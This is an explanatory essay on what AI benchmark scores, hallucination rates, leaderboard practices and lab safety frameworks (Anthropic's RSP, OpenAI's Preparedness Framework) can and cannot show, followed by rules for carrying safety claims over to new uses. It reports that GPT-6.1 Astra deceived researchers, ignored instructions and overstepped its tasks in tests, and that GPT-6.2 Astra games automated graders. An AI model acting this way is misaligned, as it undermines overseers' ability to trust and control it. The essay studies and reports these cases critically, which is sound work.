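Carbon answered 100 more questions correctly than Argon but also gave 25 more wrong answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If one wrong answer does as much harm as four right answers do good, the two models are about equally useful. Carbon is the better choice for casual questions, where mistakes do little harm, but a pharmacist checking doses might prefer Argon.

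Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and so weights them equally. On the old test, GPT-6 Astra and Argon had net scores of 43 and 42, even though GPT-6 Astra gave about two and a half times as many wrong answers as Argon.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51 percent, but it got 23 percent of its definite answers wrong (189 of about 819). The rate can rise even when a new model makes fewer mistakes. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines 200, its rate is 50 percent. If its successor gets 800 right, gets 120 wrong and declines 80, the rate rises to 60 percent, although the successor makes 80 fewer mistakes.

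This matters for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose rate was 59 percent in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), compared with 50 percent for GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the test. Its accuracy was second to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so it was between Carbon's 58 percent and Fable's 79 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra must therefore have given between about 120 and 250 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. That range is too wide to show whether the model makes more mistakes than its predecessor, but even the low end is more than twice Carbon's 46 wrong answers.

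A model can improve its hallucination rate and its accuracy at the same time. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 92 percent, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher.

"Hallucination rate" can also refer to quite different tests. OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2 percent on its own benchmark in the launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI's documentation did not even give the number of questions. The figure may be correct, but nobody outside the company can tell what kind of question it covers.

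The Artificial Analysis results support a fairly precise reliability claim if the claim names the model, the setting and the test version. Carbon's rate was 11 percent at high reasoning effort and 4 percent at medium. Argon's rate fell from 15 to 4 percent between the two versions of the test, so the drop isn't evidence that Argon became more cautious. The claim also covers only factual recall, and a model that can look things up may do much better.

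### Choosing which results to publish

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating, much like a chess player's. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

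Choosing the highest of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if nobody cheats. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance moves each rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top rating will be about 20 points too high on average. The site's operators defended private testing by saying it helps labs find the version people like best. That is a sensible way to choose a product, but the chosen version's rating should then come from new votes.

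In April 2025, Meta advertised a rating that put Llama 4 Maverick second on the site, but the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released for download came 32nd when the site tested it. Meta had labelled the first version experimental, and it denied training its models on test questions. TNW notes that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results. The high rating was evidence that visitors liked the experimental version's answers, not that those answers were correct, and it supported no claim about the model developers could download.

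Scores can also change after publication. TNW reports that the magazine *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement and found five altered figures. The hallucination rate listed for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. The score listed for a rival Anthropic model on a mathematics test changed from 87.8 to 78 percent, and finally to 83. Some changes favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI said that results commonly vary by a few points between runs. Vincent Sunn Chen, of the data company Snorkel AI, suggested that labs say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

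The choice of benchmarks can decide which model comes first. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on a combined index from the research institute Epoch AI, but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. The software engineering result is more useful to someone buying a model to write software.

### When a benchmark is retired

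Benchmarks become less useful over time. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test, from its main index because the best models had nearly reached the top score. In October, it also removed easy and public questions from AA-Omniscience and rewrote ambiguous or faulty ones. Models may have seen the answers to public questions in training, a problem testers call contamination. By October, 60 percent of the main index was based on questions or answers that the testers kept private.

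Artificial Analysis has good reasons to revise its index, but scores from before and after a revision are not comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in early September, 53 at the end of that month and 57 in late October, as Artificial Analysis replaced parts of the test. With the October revision, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model, one whose developer lets others download it, grew from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis was right to start a separate index that tracks progress on one continuous scale.

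OpenAI gave similar reasons in February 2026 when it stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that it had helped prepare. It had examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that more than half had tests that could reject a correct solution. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. This was sound revision because OpenAI explained the decision publicly and recommended a replacement. The old scores still support a modest claim about fixing known bugs in popular public code, but a company with private code would need to run its own trial.

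The case of GDPval is harder to judge. OpenAI created this benchmark to measure performance on economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, and it featured GPT-5.2's result when it announced the model in December 2025. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI reported no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra.

Artificial Analysis ran its own version of GDPval, in which judges compare two pieces of work without knowing which model produced them. GPT-6 Astra scored about 80 rating points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the usual chess rating formula, that gap means judges would prefer GPT-6 Astra's work about 39 percent of the time. This does not explain why OpenAI left the score out, and OpenAI's own version might have given a different result. GPT-6 Astra also gained about 80 points on another Artificial Analysis test, which covers office projects lasting several weeks. On these tests, the new model was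 better at some professional work and worse at other kinds, so buyers should test it on the kind of work they need.

### What counts as AGI

The missing GDPval score matters more because OpenAI's 2018 charter defines the company's main goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, needed a definition of AGI because its contractual rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They revised the deal again in April 2026 so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft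 no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress.

These tests could easily give different results. A supervised assistant with a billion customers might earn $100 billion without outperforming people at most jobs, while a system that could outperform them might earn very little if competitors offered the same thing cheaply. A profit test makes sense in a contract because accountants can check it, but like Tesla's subscription count, it is a poor measure of autonomy.

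On 3 September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra probably marked the beginning of AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with that phrase. The company had not changed the criterion for AGI in its 2018 charter, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. But the results at the top of its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, came mostly from difficult mathematics, ARC-AGI-3 and a hacking test, none of which covers most economically valuable work. The announcement also reported gains in using ordinary office software, which are more relevant but cover only part of most jobs.

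ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it released ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI after the model scored nearly perfectly.

Later in the year, Epoch AI tested models against the charter's standard more directly by giving six of them real tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's combined index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One research institute's tasks are a small sample of the economy, but they are closer to the charter's definition than a puzzle game is.

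When a lab calls its model AGI, the label doesn't specify a task, conditions or an error rate, so it supports no claim about reliability. It doesn't help someone decide whether to trust the model with payroll, for example.

### The automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern running on hundreds of thousands of processors by September 2026, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said OpenAI might fail completely, but thought the public should know about the plan.

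Announcing an internal target with a date was unusually open. But the announcement described the computing power the intern would use, not a test it would have to pass. Human interns may range from those who need an hour of help for every hour of useful work to those who can run a whole experiment from a short description.

GPT-6 Astra came out in the month of the deadline, and its results suggest that the answer depends on which kind of intern OpenAI had in mind. The model completed 63 percent of the 70 research tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science. This was the highest score when Artificial Analysis added the test to its index on 27 October, but Gemini 4 Carbon passed it the next day. Scientists wrote the tasks, and a model passes one only if its work passes every check. A supervisor who has clearly defined jobs and can check the results quickly could get a lot done with such a system.

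Research supervisors often give vaguer instructions than that. Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra brilliant at very hard problems but poor at working out what its user wanted. He also thought it too inclined to produce whatever an automated grader would score highly, which is a serious fault in a researcher. He based this on his own impressions and other users' comments, not a controlled test, but Altman also conceded that OpenAI had more to do to make the new models pleasant to work with. Epoch's trial suggests the same, although the standard for an employee is presumably higher than for an intern.

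OpenAI could settle whether it met the target by publishing a list of the research projects it gave the system, the hours of human help each one took, and the share whose results were replicated. It could then use the same list in March 2028. Without such evidence, users can claim at most that GPT-6 Astra completes roughly five in eight well-specified research tasks, which doesn't establish how well it does research when nobody has written the checks beforehand.

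### Google DeepMind on self-improvement

OpenAI's target is part of the larger question of whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Google DeepMind made two statements in the autumn of 2026 that seem to support opposite answers.

In October the lab reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Argon had scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.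 He used the term to mean AI that helps to build its successors.

AI can contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster. Suppose a lab's capability index rises by 10 points in a year, all of it thanks to human researchers. The next year's problems are harder, so the same researchers working alone would gain only 6 points, but AI tools add another 4 and the index again rises by 10. The lab could accurately report both that progress had not sped up and that AI was a major reason for that year's progress.

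The lab's statements about causes are harder to reconcile. If the recent gains Kavukcuoglu described included Argon, he emphasised AI's help where the October report had emphasised computing power and organisation. He may have been thinking of later work, such as Carbon, which appeared in late October and scored 9 points higher than Argon on Artificial Analysis's index at the same price per word. He may also have meant that Google was releasing models more quickly, which is how The News International presented his remarks. A lab can release models more often without each one being a bigger advance.

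The October report is the stronger evidence because it gave figures that Google can update. Google could publish the same two numbers again to show whether the share of code changes needing a person has fallen sharply since then, or whether the index has bent upwards. It could measure how much AI contributes by assigning similar projects to teams with and without AI tools and comparing how long they take.

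Neither statement covers how often Gemini gets a customer's task right. The most useful figure for a customer is the 88 percent of changes that still involved people, though it describes Google's engineers working on Google's code. A business that wants to let Gemini alter its software with nobody checking therefore cannot cite Google's usual practice as a precedent.

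## When AI labs revise their own safety commitments

AI labs can miss their safety goals as well as their capability goals. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and aligning it means getting it to act reliably as its developers intend. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured as of that July.

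The plan had a clearer success criterion than most. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, that solving the problem included convincing other machine-learning and safety researchers that it was solved, and admitted that the effort might fail. In May 2024 the Superalignment team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other groups. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received its promised share of computing power.

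The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI has not yet missed its deadline. But *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, still described alignment as a challenge for the whole field. At the time, OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. OpenAI does a lot of alignment research, but the assurances in its 2023 plan depended on a team that lasted ten months.

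### How a safety framework works

AI labs now make their most detailed safety promises in safety frameworks, which are company policies for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The main parts of a framework are a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, and the safeguards the lab must have in place if it has.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set one of its thresholds at the ability to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, who wanted to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to fully test any model that was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. If the company could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

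A model over that threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model. If they were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same protection. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model. It also had to pause training on any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

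Anthropic has revised all three parts. In October 2024 it decided that an AI's ability to copy itself and survive without help would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards. That ability would instead lead to more tests and faster preparation of those safeguards, because Anthropic had concluded that the danger at that stage did not justify ASL-3.

In the same update, Anthropic doubled the interval between tests from three months to six because it wanted to give its staff time to test properly. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that its latest tests had been three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Such an argument can account for new dangers but is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed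 test.

In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people ASL-3 security had to stop. These could include employees with lasting access to a model's files. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its restrictions. That argument is reasonable, but when Anthropic first activated ASL-3 later that month, the standard covered fewer threats than it had a few weeks earlier.

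### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

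| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Use equivalent temporary measures, or withdraw the model and pause training | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| If a rival is less careful | Anthropic might lower its safeguards | Anthropic has no duty to delay if that rival is at or near the frontier |
| Main threshold for AI research | Automating the work of an entry-level researcher, with a higher level for dramatic acceleration | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
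| Reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when it deploys a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic has two close rivals, one careful and one reckless, neither situation applies and Anthropic can continue.

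The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. Anthropic had already said in a footnote to the 2025 policy that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that readers could easily think it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Still, the 2025 policy required a pause unless Anthropic invoked the exception, while the new one requires a pause only if Anthropic finds that one of the two situations applies.

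Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for revising its safety commitments. First, its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory trials finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had moved slowly on AI safety. Third, the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible".

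An executive also told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If a careful lab stops and careless ones carry on, the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

The weakness of this reasoning is that every lab can use it. Suppose ten labs each add a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year. Each can say that stopping alone would remove only a tenth of the danger, yet together they create a risk of about 1 percent a year. Anthropic has adopted two useful checks, though they don't reduce this combined risk. It has promised to say when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and its board and an independent trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals.

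Anthropic made the change openly. It announced and explained the change and kept the old versions of the policy on its website. It also rejected the easier option of defining the higher safety levels loosely enough that it could meet them. But people can no longer rely on its old promise to keep risk acceptable whatever its rivals did.

The change to the research threshold received less attention. Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do an entry-level researcher's job, but that this ability was getting harder to rule out. The new policy has no threshold for that ability. A new category, for AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, covers much of the same danger. Anthropic says it expects to keep showing that its models will not commit such sabotage, but does not guarantee it.

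Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress on them. By April 2026 it had met two, one of which was to launch ambitious security research projects. Launching a project is easy to verify but is weak evidence that security improved, and the company replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Its risk reports give outsiders more to examine, and the evaluation group METR published a critical review of part of one in October 2026.

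### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision on pauses. According to TNW's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

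Anthropic did drop its unilateral commitment, as its critics say, but that does not establish that its models are more dangerous than its competitors'. The number of signatures measures how many people agree with the critics, not how safe the company is.

In February, Anthropic argued that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace. In April, it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company has that freedom, and the statement does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

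### OpenAI's 2025 framework

OpenAI also made some of its commitments depend on competitors. Under its first framework, from 2023, the company rated models from low to critical risk and could not release any rated above medium (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only two levels, High and Critical. Models with High capability need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and models with Critical capability also need them during development.

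The old ratings already took safeguards into account, so this is a smaller retreat from "nothing above medium" than it sounds. A dangerous model with good enough protection could have scored medium and gone on sale. The new version also puts more emphasis on models that misbehave inside the company. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought it was clearer than the old one but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

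The new clause on rivals lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2025 footnote, although the requirement for stronger safeguards is easy to meet if the rival has almost none.

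OpenAI also stopped rating models on persuasion, even though recent ones had been rated medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He also reported that OpenAI's own o3 model had recommended restoring persuasion to the framework, at least as a subject for research. OpenAI announced the change, but without the old rating, outsiders cannot see whether later models have passed medium.

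Of OpenAI's changes to its Preparedness Framework, the one covering fine-tuned models, which are existing models with extra training, comes closest to quiet redefinition. A former employee complained that OpenAI had dropped a requirement to test these models and left this off its list of changes, according to Briefly's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety*. Under the new framework, a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in capability. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), does not mention this.

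### The Astra models

OpenAI's rule for Critical models was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

OpenAI had also had a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and required stronger isolation and constant monitoring for Astra. The monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Many Astra projects stopped until they met the new security rules, but some training and testing continued.

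On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model within days, with extra safeguards.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on whether the August measures count as the safeguards it had promised to specify. It had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it was still promising that update, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also reported. OpenAI spent time and money on safety, but outsiders had no published Critical standard to check the result against.

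OpenAI's decision about its next model is better evidence that the company will accept a commercial cost. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had ignored instructions in tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, which would have made these faults more dangerous.

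If every model passed its alignment tests, outsiders could not tell whether the standard was demanding. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI's standard can stop a release, but not that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, met the same standard. Checking that would require both models' results on the same tests and the pass mark OpenAI used each time. Some outsiders may get closer to this information, because OpenAI has begun letting four outside groups assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

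### Khlaaf and West on borrowed safety terms

A more basic objection is that labs should not set these standards at all. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones. They are especially worried about military use.

Their argument begins with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop risk analysis, thought experts should estimate a technology's risks and society should decide how much risk to accept. He proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. Engineers could then design a plant to stay well below that limit.

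Engineers also limit how often individual protective systems may fail when needed. The limit is one time in ten at safety integrity level 1 and one time in 10,000 at level 4. Over 100 emergencies, a level 1 shutdown system could fail ten times, while a level 4 system would have at most about a 1 percent chance of failing at all.

Khlaaf and West argue that labs skip the step in which society decides how much risk is acceptable, and that they use the terms of safety engineering without its rigor. Engineers make a safety case to show that a system meets an existing limit in a particular use. Google DeepMind's framework instead described using a safety case to set a target. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers often use "red teaming" to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model.

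They warn that a defence official could see a familiar term and assume that a product meets military standards. They compare general AI tests with aircraft certification, in which regulators approve a particular design against specific requirements. They argue that a model's score on puzzles cannot show that it is fit to identify targets, just as no general test can certify every kind of vehicle.

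The claims about terminology mostly hold up when checked against the labs' own documents. OpenAI defines how large a harm must be to count as severe but gives no acceptable probability, so "sufficiently minimize" could mean an annual chance of one in a hundred or one in ten million. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case likewise had to choose their own threshold for severe harm. Later events also support the warning about competition. Ten months after the paper appeared, Anthropic weakened its commitment and gave competition as a reason.

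Safety-case researchers can reply that the method is sound. Buhl and colleagues suggested a numerical limit for catastrophic events, so a lab could adopt one. OpenAI has conceded part of the criticism. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day it confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is difficult to foresee.

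Other parts of the argument rest on judgement. Khlaaf and West believe elected governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, and they see letting technologists decide as a sign of autocracy. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that third parties should ideally judge whether labs' safety arguments are good enough, perhaps under national laws. Khlaaf and West also treat the AI race as a pretext for lowering standards. The labs' policies do show the influence of competition, but they don't show that the labs' worries about it are insincere.

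Some of the paper's technical claims no longer hold. It dismisses many dangerous capabilities as speculative and says that neural networks cannot solve problems outside their training data. Since then, models have mastered unfamiliar games and solved open mathematical problems, and Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Testing for dangerous capabilities is worthwhile, though it is not a full safety assessment.

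The link to military harm is also less direct than Khlaaf and West suggest. They describe an Israeli algorithm that used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area of Gaza. It did not account for phones that were switched off or for children who had no phone. This is a serious example of a bad measure, but the error did not come from a lab's redefinition of "safety case". They also do not identify a weapon that officials approved because of such a redefinition.

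Their point about specific uses still holds despite these objections. Israeli forces have also used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models have been less accurate in Arabic than in English. A model that can break into a well-protected network may still mistranslate a phone call. An army that uses such a model to help choose targets needs to test it on that task and set its own error limit, because neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's sets one.

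## Which safety claims still hold after a goal changes

Retesting a system after every change of goal would be slow, expensive and sometimes unnecessary, though it would be the most cautious policy. If a shuttle is safe on every street in town, developers don't need a new study to show that it is safe on one of them. In most cases, five rules are enough to determine which claims carry over to a new goal and which need new evidence.

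### Limits and averages

If a claim that harm stays below a stated level is true everywhere in a domain, it is also true in any part of that domain. Suppose the university had shown that its shuttle injures at most 10 people per million trips on every street, at every hour and in all weather. That limit would also hold on the campus loop by day, at night or across any mix of the two, since an average of rates no higher than 10 cannot exceed 10.

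Claims like this are rare because supporting one requires testing the worst street at the worst hour instead of collecting data from ordinary trips. The limit may also be too loose to be useful. In the invented figures, the shuttle injures 1 person per million trips by day and human-driven buses injure 1.5. A limit of 10 per million trips would not by itself show that the shuttle is safer than a bus.

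The rule fails if the smaller goal adds something the larger one never included, such as the dry-weather shuttle's plan for a sudden storm. Simply stopping may not be safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. People may also behave differently around a smaller service. Students who see the shuttle pass every ten minutes may learn that it always brakes for them and start stepping out in front of it.

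A claim about the average over a whole domain does not carry over to part of that domain, because the average depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. The hypothetical shuttle injures 3.4 people per million trips when it runs day and night. If the university ran it only at night and used ordinary buses during the day, its rate would be 9 per million. The case-mix rule used for Waymo's cities gives an upper bound on the night rate, but that bound can be far above the true rate.

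An average for a whole domain still holds for a chosen part of it if the risk is the same throughout, or if there is good evidence that the chosen part is easier than the rest. The university has such evidence for daytime because it counted day and night trips separately. Without separate counts, it would have to assume that daylight is easier for the shuttle because it is easier for people.

### Supervisors, outcomes and versions

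A claim that a system is safe with a human supervisor does not establish that it is safe without one. As the Tesla calculation showed, very different software can have the same crash rate when drivers catch its errors. Suppose the attendant pressed the stop button on 40 of 20,000 loops last year and nobody was hurt. Without an attendant, anywhere from none to all of those 40 loops might have ended in a collision, and we cannot tell how many from the injury record.

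The record would describe the software alone if nobody had touched the button in all 20,000 loops and the attendant had not helped in any other way. The second condition is hard to meet, because an attendant may prevent injuries just by telling passengers to sit down. Even if both conditions were met, the rule of three would allow for a rate as high as one dangerous error in about 6,700 loops.

Adding a supervisor can also invalidate an old safety claim, because a person who can intervene may prevent some accidents and cause others. The remote agent's wrong answer about the Austin school bus, for example, could have caused one. A supervised system therefore needs its own safety record too.

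A safety claim about one outcome does not support a claim about another, because the two outcomes can have different causes. A shuttle that brakes hard at the slightest sign of an obstacle may have very few collisions but throw standing passengers to the floor. Similarly, Waymo's low injury rate was not evidence that its cars stopped for school buses.

A limit on one outcome also holds for any narrower outcome it includes. If a shuttle injures or kills at most 10 people per 10 million trips, it also kills at most 10. A comparison between systems might not hold for the narrower outcome. Suppose that over 10 million trips, buses injure 19 people and kill 1, while the shuttle injures 8 and kills 2. The shuttle then causes half as many casualties as the buses but twice as many deaths.

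When a system changes, someone needs to analyze what the change affects before anyone relies on the old results. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against assuming that evidence remains valid after a material change, but it is difficult to decide which changes are material.

In conventional software, engineers can often trace what a change affects. If the university replaces the program that displays the next stop, and the display has its own computer and power supply, the driving tests still apply. If the display shares a computer with the brakes, a fault in it might delay braking, so engineers should repeat the braking tests. Neural networks are harder to analyse, because training one on pictures of snow can change how it interprets pictures of sunshine. Unless engineers can show otherwise, they should assume that new training affects everything the network does.

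Developers can make a safety claim easier to recheck by stating in advance which later versions it covers. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company extended this argument to future models within a specified scope. Readers could then check whether a new model fell within that scope, though they still had to judge whether the scope was sensible.

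Here are the five rules, applied to changes the university might make.

| Original claim | Change | Does the claim carry over? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 injuries per million trips on every street, at every hour, in all weather | Only the loop, by day, in the dry | Yes, for ordinary driving | Tests of leaving the road safely at dusk or in a storm |
| An average of 3.4 injuries per million trips, day and night | Only night trips | No | A separate count of night trips |
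| No injuries in a year with an attendant | No attendant | No | A study of what would have happened at each press of the button, then closely watched trips without an attendant |
| Fewer collisions than buses | An advertisement promising fewer injured passengers | No | A count of falls and other injuries on board |
| A year of safe trips with one software release | New camera software | Only for functions that the change cannot affect | An analysis of the change, then new tests of everything it might affect |

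The university's original promise does not hold under any of these rules. It compared the shuttle's average with that of buses across the whole town, so it would not have applied to the loop even if it had been true. The university can now base its claims only on its year of trips on the loop, and only for the conditions of those trips.

That claim can't be extended to new routes either. If the university adds a stop at the hospital next year, the shuttle will have to drive on a road where it has no record. A limit that holds everywhere in the town also holds on the loop, but the reverse may not be true.

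### Choosing a route because it passed

The university could also have found its loop by testing many routes and keeping one that went well. Narrowing a goal this way can make an unsafe route look safe.

Suppose a route is unacceptable if the attendant has to step in on one trip in ten. To pass, the shuttle must complete 29 trips in a row without help. A single unacceptable route has only about a 5 percent chance of passing (0.9²⁹). But if the university tests 20 such routes, the chance that all of them fail is about 36 percent (0.95²⁰), so the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 64 percent.

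Even if no route in a town were acceptable, the university would probably still find one to advertise. It could truthfully report 29 trips on that route without an intervention, and readers could not detect the problem unless it also reported the 19 routes it had rejected. The same problem arose with Meta's 27 private versions of Llama 4.

Testing the chosen route on new trips solves most of this problem. The university should take the route that passed, set aside its first 29 trips and run 29 more with the same pass mark. An unacceptable route has a 5 percent chance of passing again. If all 20 routes are unacceptable, the chance that at least one passes both rounds is 1 − (1 − 0.05²)²⁰, which is also about 5 percent.

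The university could instead use a single, stricter test that required every route to complete 57 trips without help. The chance that at least one bad route would pass would again be about 5 percent, but the university would have to plan for 1,140 trips. Two rounds take about 610 on average, because usually only one bad route reaches the second round.

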